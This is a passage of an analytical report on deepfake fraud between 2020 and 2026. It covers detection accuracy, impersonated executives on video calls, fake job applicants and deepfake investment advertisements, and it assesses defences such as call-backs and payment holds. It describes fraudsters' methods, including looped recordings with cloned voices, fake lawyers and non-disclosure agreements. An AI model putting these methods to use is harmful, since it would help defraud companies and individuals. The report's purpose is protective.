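Shykula and colleagues overstate their result when they subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore" and describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The students called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they were plainly picking up something in the generated ones. The subtitle does fit the clips that LTX 2.3, a free model released in March 2026 that anyone could download, made from a single frame of real footage. The students called those clips fake about as often as they did real ones, which made them the most deceptive in the test. Viewers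 caught about three-quarters of the clips from two of the commercial generators, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6.

The same students also judged older kinds of fake. They spotted 80% of the SadTalker clips, in which a photograph talks, but only 43% of InSwapper's face swaps and 45% of the clips from a lip-sync tool called LatentSync. The samples for individual tools were small, with 46 answers for InSwapper, and muting the clips removed sound that would have made the lip-syncs easier to spot. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a face swap or lip-sync leaves most of a real video untouched. Fraudsters who alter genuine interviews are therefore using a method whose faults are hard to see.

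In other studies, people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes ranges from somewhat better than guessing to worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, cited by Müller and Choong, put accuracy at 55.5% across all kinds of deepfake and 62% for audio. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of still images of faces and found that untrained people often did little better than chance. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard scam calls and labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly. With 16 clips and so few listeners, a handful of misleading recordings could explain a score below 50%. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rate cloned voices as more human than real ones, as they sometimes do with artificial faces, and found that they don't yet.

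Practice helps a little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged videos from an older collection, learned the right answers, and judged them again. Their accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%, even though they had already seen the same videos. They overrated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players caught about as many fakes as before, but they had become more suspicious of real recordings, and the share they correctly recognised fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Most of the players were young, though, and had come to a website to look for fakes, so the results are weak evidence of how a 75-year-old would judge a phone call in which he hears his daughter crying.

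### Detection software outside the laboratory

Software detects fake voices much better than people do on the recordings that researchers usually test it with. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. But the test clips came from public research collections, and accuracy fell to 84% on clips made with the type of speech model that now dominates free voice cloning. Müller works for Resemble AI, whose cloning product was among those the study tested.

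*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) found that detectors' error rates were about 200% to 1,000% higher on recordings from the open internet than on a standard test set. Many did no better than guessing on the internet recordings, and more training on the standard set did not help.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) repeated the test with fakes that circulated in 2024. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Free detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic collections. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). Careful tuning closed part of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild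 Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retuned a simple free method and got 81%, against 82% for the leading commercial detector.

Detectors struggle with new generators even under controlled conditions. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on their clips, after training all nine on a collection of face manipulations from 2019. One that had scored an AUC of 0.94 on older kinds of fake dropped to 0.50. The best of the nine reached 0.70. When the researchers retrained that one on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial systems, none of which it had trained on. It stayed at 0.70 on the fourth, Kling 3.0, and retraining on a different generator made it slightly worse overall. Detectors can improve, but someone has to keep collecting new fakes, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will help.

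More encouragingly, three of the detectors did fairly well on the LTX 2.3 clips that people couldn't tell from real footage, with AUCs around 0.8. Software and people evidently pick up different traces, so a platform that screened advertisements automatically could catch some fakes that viewers wouldn't notice. Phone calls are harder to screen because, as Barrington and colleagues point out, most detection works after the event, and monitoring every call would raise privacy problems.

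### "No barrier to entry", and whether video lagged

Simon Mylius told The Guardian in February 2026 that there was "effectively no barrier to entry". This had been true of faking a recorded voice for at least a year, because several services charged nothing and took the user's word about consent. It is nearly true of lip-sync videos, although running a free model still takes some technical ability. Live face swaps are the exception because they need a gaming computer and a difficult installation. Haotian's revenue shows that many people would rather pay than attempt it. A few hundred dollars is trivial for an organised gang but might deter someone trying a first fraud alone.

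Mylius's phrase also applies only to making the fake. Carpenter's recording reached voters because a telecommunications company transmitted the calls.

Fred Heiding said in the same article that voice cloning was already good enough for fraud but video was not. On the averages above, people were about equally bad at recognising ElevenLabs clones and the newest generated video, at 64% for both. All the video models in that test were available by the month he spoke except LTX 2.3, which followed in March, so for short recorded clips his remark was out of date almost immediately. The comparison is rough, because the video clips were silent and lasted five seconds, and a cloned voice doesn't have to keep a face, background and hands consistent.

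Heiding was closer to right about live video. Even in late 2026, a fraudster had to choose between a quick face swap that might flicker and a steadier one that lagged by almost two seconds, and Kravtsov and colleagues' talking photograph couldn't lean forward. But Heiding was judging whether the tools were useful to fraudsters, who don't need them to be perfect. Two months before he spoke, UNODC officials were already listing live face-swap tools that criminals might be using.

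## Fake executives and job candidates on live calls, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. He set aside his doubts and joined the meeting, where he saw several people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, put the loss at $25.6 million, which other outlets round to $25 million or $26 million.

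The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, about a week after the first contact. Police received a report on 29 January and announced the case a few days later without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. Police superintendent Baron Chan's remark that "everyone [he saw] was fake" spread around the world through Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*.

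The police concluded that the video was prerecorded, though many people thought a team of impostors had used deepfakes to impersonate others live. Chan told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, stated more firmly that the meeting was a recording and that the employee and the fraudster did not interact in it at all.

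A recording could pass for a live meeting because of how the fraudsters arranged the call. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the fake chief financial officer spent most of the time giving investment instructions and ended the call in a hurry. The junior employee had little reason to interrupt a senior executive, so he was unlikely to discover that nobody could answer him. The fraudster sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message, so the video only had to establish who was giving the orders.

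Fraudsters, possibly the same gang, used the method again that May. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake finance chief and sent almost HK$4 million, about $510,000. Police believed the fraudsters had altered public videos and played them during the call.

Live fakes were possible at the time, but not very good. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, tried to make one of himself after the fraud. He told the World Economic Forum, in *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), that it took him about 45 minutes with free software and that the result "wasn't particularly convincing".

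### The Singapore payment

The payment of almost $500,000 that The Guardian mentioned in February 2026 was made in March 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes the events day by day. The sum in its title is in Singapore dollars.

On 24 March someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. The impostor told the director to join a video conference about restructuring the regional business and to contact a partner at a law firm. The supposed lawyer then rang, stressed confidentiality and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day the fraudsters brought the conference forward, and the director joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive, among others. On 26 March the director sent just over $499,000 from the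 company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore.

On 27 March the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. This made the director suspicious, and he alerted HSBC, which told the police. About $494,000 had already gone to Hong Kong, where police froze all of it on 28 March. Singapore police seized the remaining $5,000 or so. The Guardian's figure is therefore the amount the director paid, and the company may have lost nothing.

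The police did not say whether the fake chief executive was live or recorded. They described the lawyer's part in some detail, and it seems to have mattered at least as much as the fake executive, because the lawyer gave the director a reason to keep the deal from colleagues who might have recognised the fraud.

### LastPass, DNB and Veriff

On 10 April 2024 an employee of LastPass, which makes a password manager, received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail from someone imitating the chief executive, Karim Toubba. The voicemail used a cloned voice. The employee ignored them all and told the security team, because LastPass doesn't normally do business on WhatsApp and the messages pressed for a quick response. Kosak (2024) published the story the same day in *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee*.

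Staff at DNB, a Norwegian bank, knowingly let fraudsters hold a meeting with them. On 21 January 2025, managers at several of its foreign offices received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the finance chief, Ida Lerner, and the chief executive, Kjerstin Braathen. According to BankShift's *DNB exposed to sophisticated deepfake attack* (2025), the manager in Singapore reported the message to the security department, which recognised an attempted fraud and decided to watch. Two days later, on Microsoft Teams, a fake Braathen discussed strategy with colleagues and outsiders. A fake Lerner joined late and asked the bank to transfer several million Singapore dollars for a unique investment opportunity. The staff broke off contact when payment instructions appeared on the screen.

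Braathen thought the voices and faces were credible when she saw the recording. She did notice that she was wearing summer clothes.

Atherton wrote in his November 2025 roundup that the case showed "real-time multi-actor deepfakes are now operational". BankShift's article doesn't support this very well. When DNB reviewed the meeting, it found that the pictures and sound came from real recordings online, which the fraudsters had played on a loop. Those recordings couldn't have included a request for money for an invented deal, so the fraudsters must have added some new speech. The bank's security chief, Torgeir von Essen, said the fraudsters had adapted during the meeting. They most likely played cloned voices over looped video and relied on a choppy connection to hide the joins.

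The case of Veriff, an Estonian company that sells identity checks, is better evidence of a face being faked live. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1502*, around May 2025 an employee, Andrea Rozenberg, received an urgent WhatsApp message and then a video call that appeared to show the chief executive, Kaarel Kotkas. She noticed that the caller lacked his Estonian accent, and asked the real Kotkas about the request on the company's Slack. Kotkas called it a real-time deepfake. But the only report the database lists is his own LinkedIn post from April 2026, and his company benefits when people worry about such calls.

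A flaw in the fake helped stop the fraud only at Veriff. LastPass and DNB escaped because an employee at each distrusted a WhatsApp message supposedly from the boss and knew where to report it. This is encouraging because a company can teach employees which channels it uses more easily than it can teach them to spot a deepfake.

### Larger sums in 2026

In November 2026, US prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the scheme as using both voice and video. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) explains the usual sequence. A caller with the chief executive's voice tells an employee in accounts about a secret deal and says that the firm's solicitors will be in touch. A supposed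 solicitor then calls with the bank details. According to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), the group used the identities of real lawyers, so an employee who looked up the name would have found a real person.

The alleged victims include a British technology company that reportedly lost about $11.5 million, a pet food company in Florida ($5.2 million), a hospital system in Missouri (nearly $5 million) and a mutual fund company in Massachusetts (about $4.6 million). Together they account for a fifth of the total. Police arrested two of the accused in Spain in the summer, and the British authorities detained the other in September. No court has convicted any of them on these charges, and lawyers for the man held in Britain deny the charges against him. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026) appears to describe the same case in Australian dollars, so adding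 the two figures together would probably count the same losses twice.

If the charges are accurate, the most profitable fraud in this group did not depend on better video and used much the same plan as the $35 million theft from a Japanese firm in 2020, which also combined a director's voice with a lawyer.

A more elaborate scam took place in Singapore in May 2026. Fraudsters posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet contacted a businessman on WhatsApp about the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. They emailed him a letter with the prime minister's forged signature, which promised that the government would repay any help within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call. Fintech News Singapore lists the fake participants: the president, the prime minister, a cabinet minister, central bank officials, diplomats from Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and representatives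 of the investment company BlackRock. The meeting ended with a deepfake video of the prime minister that mentioned the businessman's attendance. He sent at least S$4.9 million, about $3.8 million, before he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, according to the Singapore Police Force (2026).

Five months earlier, a researcher whose laboratory makes a deepfake detector had predicted in Fortune (2025) that fraudsters would replace fixed videos with avatars that respond. The prime minister's closing remarks were somewhere between the two, because the fraudsters had tailored them to one viewer, who only had to listen.

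The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes a much larger loss that spring without mentioning AI. On 9 April, someone posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters called the chief executive of its Singapore firm on WhatsApp and put him in charge of an acquisition. The chief executive told his finance chief to arrange the money, and the company sent $36.3 million between 13 and 17 April, more than 70 times what the finance director sent after his Zoom call with a deepfake. The caller may have used a cloned voice, but an impostor could also have done it without one.

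This also makes official totals hard to interpret. In *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies' Senior Executives* (2026), the Singapore police counted at least ten WhatsApp frauds involving fake executives since January 2025, with losses of at least S$13.5 million. The fraudsters held a video call and altered their appearance in only some of these cases. The others may have required only the boss's name and a photograph.

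### Impostors who want a job

Some fraudsters join video calls as job applicants. In early 2026, Jason Rebholz, who runs the AI security start-up Evoke and had studied deepfakes for years, interviewed a candidate for a security researcher job. The candidate had a fake LinkedIn profile and an impressive résumé written by AI. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) reports a suspected link to North Korea.

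The Guardian reported that the candidate's video took almost a minute to appear, the background looked fake, parts of his body appeared and disappeared, and his face was soft around the edges. The World Economic Forum found much the same faults in the face-swap tools of 2024 and early 2025. Rebholz noticed the faults in the candidate's video but continued the interview because it is awkward to ask a stranger whether he is real. He later sent the recording to a contact at a detection company, who told him the image was AI-generated.

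Unlike a fake chief executive, a fake job candidate doesn't need to resemble anyone in particular, because the employer has never met him. He only needs a face that matches his documents, or one that isn't his own.

North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get remote jobs on a much larger scale. In his roundup for June and July 2025, Atherton describes this activity, logged as incident 1118, as a cluster of overlapping operations. The workers allegedly use AI to write résumés, alter profile photographs and suggest answers during interviews. Helpers in Western countries run "laptop farms", where they keep the computers employers send, so that a worker abroad appears to log in from the right place. Some workers only collect a salary, which earns foreign currency for a state under sanctions. Others steal passwords or install malicious software.

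Public estimates put the number of people involved in the thousands, but they don't measure how many use deepfakes. Some of the tactics go back to 2014, while reports of AI use began only in 2021, after the pandemic had made remote hiring normal. AI-written résumés and chatbots probably help more of these workers than face swaps do, since every applicant needs a résumé and plausible answers to technical questions.

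In incident 1117, from June 2025, attackers linked to North Korea allegedly used deepfakes of executives on Zoom to deceive an employee of a Web3 company, which works with cryptocurrency and related technology. They were phishing, trying to trick the employee into giving them access rather than requesting a payment, so even a company that checks every transfer carefully could fall for it.

### Four checks

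A company's simplest defence is to call back on a known number, as police advise families to do. Contact with the real person exposed the frauds at Arup and Veriff, as well as the fake chairman and the fake Secretary to the Cabinet, but only Rozenberg made contact before any money moved. Fraudsters plainly understand that such contact can expose them, which is why they bring non-disclosure agreements and lawyers. Heaton thinks the second voice in the American scheme was there to stop anyone from checking the first.

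A call-back therefore works best as a fixed rule for payments above a certain size. The rule spares employees from weighing the risk of fraud against the risk of annoying the chief executive or breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they can blame it if anyone objects. The phone number must come from the company's own records, because a fake lawyer will supply a fake number.

There is less evidence that requiring two people to approve a payment works. The chief executive who was deceived by the fake chairman passed the instruction to his finance chief, and the company still sent $36.3 million. A second approval adds little if both people rely on the same deceived colleague. The second approver needs to ask where the instruction came from and confirm it independently, so the protection comes from the call-back. Known cases probably understate the benefit, though, because the police or the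 press would seldom hear about a payment that a second approver refused.

A delay before the first payment to a new account gives people time to reconsider. The finance director in Singapore paid on 26 March and raised the alarm on 27 March, so a two-day hold might have kept the money in the company's account. The fake chairman's fraud lasted four days from the first transfer to its discovery, so stopping it would have required a longer hold. The fraudsters in both Singapore cases and at Arup used local accounts, so a hold only on foreign payments would not have covered those transfers.

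Delaying a payment can also delay the discovery of the fraud. The finance director became suspicious because the fraudsters asked for more money, and they might have waited to ask until the first payment arrived. The senior executives whom fraudsters impersonate also tend to have the power to waive a delay for an urgent deal.

Speed matters once the money has been sent. A man quoted in Construction Briefing said the money is probably gone within seconds of reaching the fraudsters' account. The Singapore cases are a little more hopeful, because police can often follow the money to the next bank. They froze everything the finance director had sent, two days after he paid. In another case, a commodity trading firm sent $6.6 million to Oman after a fraudster imitated a supplier's email address. The firm discovered the fraud the next day and recovered the full amount. Of the $36.3 million sent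 to the fake chairman, the authorities seized about $20.8 million. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the police had an obvious reason to publicise their successes.

Remote hires are harder to verify because the employer has no known number to call. Many companies ask for an identity document and a live picture of the applicant's face, but criminals had beaten such checks before most employers had heard of deepfakes. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a gang in Hong Kong used stolen identities and a face-swap program to apply for online loans. RTTNews reported that a gang, apparently the same one, had fooled facial recognition at least 20 times with eight identity cards.

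The Hong Kong police suggest asking the person on a call to turn their head, and asking questions an impostor couldn't answer. Either check would have exposed the recordings the fraudsters played to the Arup employee. These checks are less reliable against a live face swap, and a fake applicant with a chatbot may answer technical questions rather well. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has announced software that warns of fake participants during a call, though detectors in general have performed poorly on kinds of fakes they were not trained on.

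Requiring new employees to meet someone or collect their laptop in person defeats a face swap. These checks cost money, though, and some companies hire remotely because they have no office nearby. A gang can also send a stand-in. The North Korean schemes already rely on helpers in the country where the worker claims to live, and some of them might agree to appear in person.

### Which companies speak up

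Atherton named none of these cases in his February 2026 roundup. The entries on LastPass, DNB and North Korea were already in the database, and the one on Veriff came later. His phrase "default business model" therefore described other kinds of fraud, mainly investment advertisements, and the fake-executive cases are at most additional support for it.

Their absence doesn't mean such calls are rare. Greig said that frauds like the one at Arup happen "more frequently than a lot of people realize", and companies have good reasons not to report them. A loss embarrasses managers, worries clients and may lead to someone losing their job. Arup's East Asia chair left soon after the fraud, according to the law firm Stewarts, although the timing doesn't prove a connection. An employer that discovers it has hired a North Korean worker may also have broken sanctions by paying him, and reporting him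 to the authorities would mean admitting it.

Most of the companies that volunteered their stories had lost nothing. LastPass and Veriff both sell security products and could present the attempts as proof of their staff's vigilance. Von Essen said DNB gained more by being open about such attacks than by keeping them secret, but the attack on DNB had failed.

Official counts are also small. In June 2024, a Hong Kong legislator cited a study that had found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city. The government replied that police had received three deepfake fraud cases, including the loan gang, since they began counting in 2023. Police received three between January and November 2024. These figures exclude victims who didn't report the fraud or never realised that the face on the screen was fake, so the true number must be higher, but the figures don't show by how much.

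## Politicians and journalists in investment advertisements, 2020 to 2026

A fraudulent investment advertisement can reach hundreds of thousands of people and succeed if only a few believe it, whereas a fraudster who fakes a chief executive has to deceive a particular employee. Many of these advertisements promote "Quantum AI", supposedly an automated trading platform. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1236* (2025) describes a worldwide group of related schemes that use fake endorsements, copies of news websites and phone calls to get people to hand over money.

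### Quantum AI before and after deepfakes

The database dates Quantum AI to 1 January 2020, which its editors call an approximate placeholder. The entry's earliest reports of deepfake video are from 2023. In one Facebook advertisement, Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist and broadcaster, appeared to recommend Quantum AI. Other videos that year used real footage of Elon Musk with a new soundtrack.

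Deepfakes seem to have improved an existing way of selling fake investments. Fraudsters may have used them before anyone reported it, but they probably didn't need them at the start. Lewis sued Facebook in 2018 over scam advertisements that carried his name and photograph. In May 2024 the South China Morning Post was already calling Quantum AI an old scam.

Deepfake advertisements soon featured British prime ministers as well as Lewis and Musk. In early 2024 the media research firm Fenimore Harper found that advertisers had paid to promote more than 100 deepfake videos of Rishi Sunak on Meta's platform in a single month, and estimated that they might have reached over 400,000 people. The firm later found that more than 250 fake advertisements about his successor, Keir Starmer, had run in one month. According to Which?, a British consumer organisation, these cost £21,000, reached up to 891,834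 people and made up 43% of all Meta advertisements about Starmer.

If the highest estimate of their reach is right, the Starmer fakes cost a little over two pence per person. Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton, lost £75,000 after seeing a deepfake of Lewis. One loss of that size would pay for the Starmer advertisements more than three times over, so a campaign can be profitable even if nearly everyone who sees it ignores it.

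In May 2024 Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission warned the public about Quantum AI's fake videos of Elon Musk. The OECD's *Quantum AI Accused of Fraud Using AI Deepfakes of Elon Musk* (2024) adds that the regulator blocked the platform's website and social media pages. In 2025 fraudsters used the Quantum AI name with faked videos of A. Revanth Reddy, chief minister of the Indian state of Telangana, and the Indian philanthropist and politician Sudha Murty. In June 2026 they used it with a faked likeness of the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin (incident 1549).

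It is unclear whether a single gang runs Quantum AI. The reports in the AIID entry establish a common brand and method, but not common ownership. A fraudster who sees the pitch working can copy it without knowing who wrote it, and blocking one website does little because anybody can use the name on another.

The advertisements also proposed similar starting sums, each worth about US$250. The fake Reddy told viewers they could turn 21,000 rupees into 200,000, and the fake Roger Cook in Western Australia started from A$400. Many people can afford to risk that much on an offer they only half believe.

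The "AI" in the name is part of the sales pitch and is easily confused with the AI used to make the videos. Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Finfluencers, AI-bedrägerier och 500 miljoner försvunna* that Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, had warned about 66 supposed companies that promised quick profits from AI-driven trading. Typically, a customer's money appears to grow on a trading platform until the customer tries to withdraw it. The contact person then disappears, and a "rescue company" often offers to recover the money for a further payment. Fraudsters can do this without deepfakes, so a count of "AI investment scams" may include many that involved no AI, only false claims about AI trading software.

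### Local faces

In the cases on Atherton's February list, fraudsters adapted the pitch to one country after another. In June 2025 they impersonated a presenter from Thai PBS World, part of Thailand's public broadcaster, and the chief executive of Miss Universe in a video. In August another video featured fakes of the broadcaster's presenters and several business figures. Fakes of Malta's prime minister, Robert Abela, and Guernsey's chief minister also appeared that summer. In October fraudsters impersonated Maltese ministers, financial experts and news organisations to promote a platform called NethertoxAGENT.

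The Cook advertisement followed on YouTube in November, and within a week a fake of Greece's finance minister, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, was circulating on Facebook. A fake of the president of Cyprus, Nikos Christodoulides, appeared in December.

Guernsey has only about 65,000 inhabitants. Scammers who had to hire actors and a film crew would hardly bother with so small a market, but another lip-sync video costs a few cents in computing, and one or two victims would cover the advertising. Their targeting of such places is some of the better evidence for Atherton's view that impersonation has become a repeatable process, though it fits equally well with many small groups copying one another.

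Fraudsters seem to prefer impersonating people whose work concerns money. Besides Pierrakakis, they have repeatedly impersonated India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. In *AI Incident Roundup – May, June, and July 2026*, Atherton lists her alongside a former deputy prime minister of Mongolia and the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey. Finance ministers don't normally advertise trading platforms, but an endorsement from one, unlike an endorsement from a film star, suggests that the state has approved the scheme.

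Among the politicians' cases above, the February list gives a loss only for Cyprus, where people reportedly lost thousands of euros. The people behind most of these advertisements remain unknown, but the database attributes a fake of Abela to a Ukrainian national.

### Sweden's half a billion kronor

Sweden had by far the largest loss in the February list. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* reports that deepfake advertisements on Meta's platforms defrauded at least 5,000 people of around SEK 500 million (about $52.5 million) in 2025, an average of about SEK 100,000 each. The fraudsters used the likenesses of Gabriel Mellqvist, a financial journalist, and Günter Mårder, a well-known investor.

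This fraud was a pump-and-dump scheme, which works differently from Quantum AI. The bank Nordea explains that fraudsters in such schemes persuade people to buy a cheap share, wait for the demand to raise its price and then sell their own holdings. For example, if the fraudsters buy at SEK 1 and their advertisements push the price to SEK 3, a saver who spends SEK 30,000 at that price gets 10,000 shares. When the fraudsters sell and the price falls back to SEK 1, the saver has lost SEK 20,000 but still owns real shares.

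This makes the loss harder to measure than the loss from a transfer to a fake trading platform. The amount depends on the date chosen for the final share price, and someone who sold early may have made money.

Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) credits the figures to Finansinspektionen, the financial regulator, while Staunstrup credits the SEK 500 million to SVT, the public television broadcaster. Omni is probably right, since a regulator is better placed than a broadcaster to estimate losses from share trading. The reports don't explain how anyone arrived at the two round numbers.

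The sources also leave the role of deepfakes uncertain. Sveriges Radio's *Small savers defrauded out of half a billion* (2025) attributes the whole loss to pump-and-dump scams on social media in which fraudsters used fake financial profiles. The broadcaster's English-language version, *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025), refers in its headline to "AI-powered deepfake investment scams". The AIID's title goes further, attributing the fraud against all 5,000 people to deepfake advertisements.

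Translation may have contributed to the confusion. The Swedish word *profil* can mean a well-known person or a social media account. Some of the coverage is about finance personalities whose identities fraudsters stole, and some is about fake accounts that fraudsters made with AI. An account with Mårder's name and photograph isn't necessarily a deepfake. Nordea's fraud expert, Amalia Krantz, mentions advertisements that use only a known investor's name and image. She calls the method "nothing new".

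Deepfakes could therefore account for anything from a small part of the SEK 500 million to all of it. Nobody seems to have published how many of the 5,000 had watched a faked video, or how many would have bought the shares after seeing only a photograph.

The average is also a poor guide to what a typical victim lost. The Swedish police counted 371 people who each lost more than SEK 1 million to fraud of all kinds in 2025, most often to investment fraud. If 200 of the 5,000 savers had lost SEK 1 million each, the other 4,800 would have lost an average of SEK 62,500.

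Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026) gives a broader total of about SEK 1.5 billion for suspected and confirmed investment fraud in 2025, based on a survey of about 200 financial institutions. The regulator noted a sharp rise in pump-and-dump schemes and mentioned deepfakes as an example of how sophisticated the frauds can be. The SEK 500 million in pump-and-dump losses that Swedish media reported in October would be about a third of that total. This share is very rough, because the year was not yet over and the two totals may not cover the same kinds of case.

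In November 2026, Karlgren (2026) repeated the total in *Investeringsbedrägerier*, writing that consumers had lost nearly SEK 1.5 billion. He did not mention that some of the cases were only suspected. By then, the regulator was asking 170 financial companies how they detect and prevent such fraud.

Fraud through bank transfers and cards, by contrast, fell to just under SEK 575 million in the first half of 2025, according to Finansinspektionen, 36% less than a year earlier and half the peak of late 2023. The regulator thought greater public awareness and banks' limits and delays on payments had probably helped. Pump-and-dump avoids such controls because the victim buys a share instead of sending money to the fraudster. Some fraudsters may have switched methods for that reason, though it is impossible to tell from the figures.

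### What individual victims lost

Most other losses in the database come from news stories about one person or couple. The table lists nine of these losses, roughly from largest to smallest. It covers cases from the February and August roundups, Healey's case, and one from the AI Incident Database's *Victims of impersonation scams*.

| Person in the fake | Victim | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney, Canadian prime minister | Older person in Ontario | Nearly $1 million |
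| Sadhguru, Indian spiritual leader | Woman of 57 in Bengaluru | ₹37.5 million (about $425,000) |
| Martin Lewis | Wayne Luxon, Somerset | £140,000 |
| Elon Musk | Couple in Ottawa | CA$177,023 |
| Martin Lewis | Des Healey, Brighton | £75,000 |
| Elon Musk | Older woman in the US | $50,000 |
| Elon Musk | Couple in Florida | $45,000 |
| Not specified | Couple in Turkey | 1.5 million lira (about $35,000) |
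| MrBeast, YouTube star | Woman in Guelph, Ontario | $14,000 |

Healey's loss, the middle one, is about nine times the Swedish average. The gap is probably due more to news coverage than to the relative danger of the schemes, because a local newspaper is more likely to write about someone who lost a house deposit than someone who lost $250.

The gap between a first payment of $250 and a loss of $50,000 also suggests that the video may play only a small part in the fraud. It attracts the victim's attention and perhaps a first deposit. The later payments usually follow calls and messages from people posing as account managers. In the Sadhguru case, the database names two men, "Waleed B" and "Michael C", and a trading platform called Mirrox, and lists Zoom among the services involved.

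The American woman who lost money to a fake Musk paid with gift cards as well as cryptocurrency, two of the payment methods the Federal Trade Commission warns about.

The AIID dates Luxon's loss to 1 January 2020, but this is probably a placeholder, since the editors used the same day as a placeholder for Quantum AI. If the date were right, a deepfake of Lewis would have been on Facebook three years before the first one in the Quantum AI entry. Carney's case is dated July 2025 but entered the database only the following summer.

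### Why a familiar presenter persuades

Atherton attributes the success of these advertisements to the legitimacy that fraudsters borrow from "familiar faces and trusted formats". *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, reports an experiment that supports the general idea. Students read identical articles attributed to sources they either trusted or distrusted. They learned the facts equally well in both cases, but more of them adopted an article's view when they trusted its supposed source, a difference that had disappeared four weeks later.

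A fraudster needs the trust to last only until the viewer leaves a phone number or makes a deposit. But Hovland and Weiss measured opinions on public questions, so their experiment can't show how much a deepfake would add to a fraud. That would require comparing how many people send money after watching a cloned presenter with how many do so after seeing his photograph.

Lewis is a particularly useful person to impersonate because he is famous for helping people avoid bad deals. Viewers who would ignore a stranger's investment tip may assume that he has checked one that appears to come from him. People can also trust a familiar figure who has no institution behind them. More than one in five Swedes aged 20 to 29 trust financial information from "finfluencers", people who give money advice on social media, according to Staunstrup's account of the regulator's surveys.

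A guest in a news interview seems more believable than someone speaking directly to the camera in an advertisement, because interviewers are supposed to ask awkward questions. Fraudsters have also used *Dragons' Den*, a television programme in which wealthy investors question people about their businesses and usually turn them down. In December 2025, Canadians saw the programme combined with a fake Musk (incident 1325). In Britain, Quantum AI advertisements linked to fake BBC articles with deepfakes of Lewis and Peter Jones, one of the programme's investors.

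A viewer who clicks on the advertisement may land on a copy of a newspaper's website. According to the AI Incident Database, advertisements on Reddit in June 2026 led to cloned pages of the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian that promoted platforms such as Wencoin STX and Warrior Coin AI. Someone who doubts the video may take the article as independent confirmation, though the same fraudsters supplied both.

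Other fakes barely resemble endorsements. One set showed invented confrontations between Bailey and the politician Nigel Farage on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. A fake video from 2026 claimed to show an attack on Lewis's wife, the broadcaster Lara Lewington. People click because they want to know what happened, and the investment pitch can come later. A central bank governor would seem odd recommending cryptocurrency, but in this kind of fake he can instead appear angry that a secret investment has been revealed.

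Fake news articles can also deceive people without a deepfake. Fraudsters promoted a scheme called Boulder Sparhaven with an article, apparently written by AI, that presented a fake interview between the Australian finance presenter Alan Kohler and Michele Bullock, governor of the country's central bank. CBC News found similar advertisements in Canada that used fake CBC articles. If text and a familiar logo are enough to convince some victims, better detection of faked video would not stop all of these frauds.

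### Election candidates

Elections help fraudsters because people see politicians' faces every day and have a reason to click on political news. The Sunak advertisements appeared in the months before a British general election. Before Canada's federal election in 2025, fake CBC stories about the campaign led readers to investment schemes. During the Irish presidential campaign that autumn, Bank of Ireland warned about investment videos that copied the face and voice of the candidate Heather Humphreys.

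In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned about cloned voices of candidates. Cloned voices can be used for politics or fraud. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire included no request for money, whereas purportedly AI-generated videos of Ghana's president, John Mahama, from May 2026 included requests for money and personal data (incident 1579).

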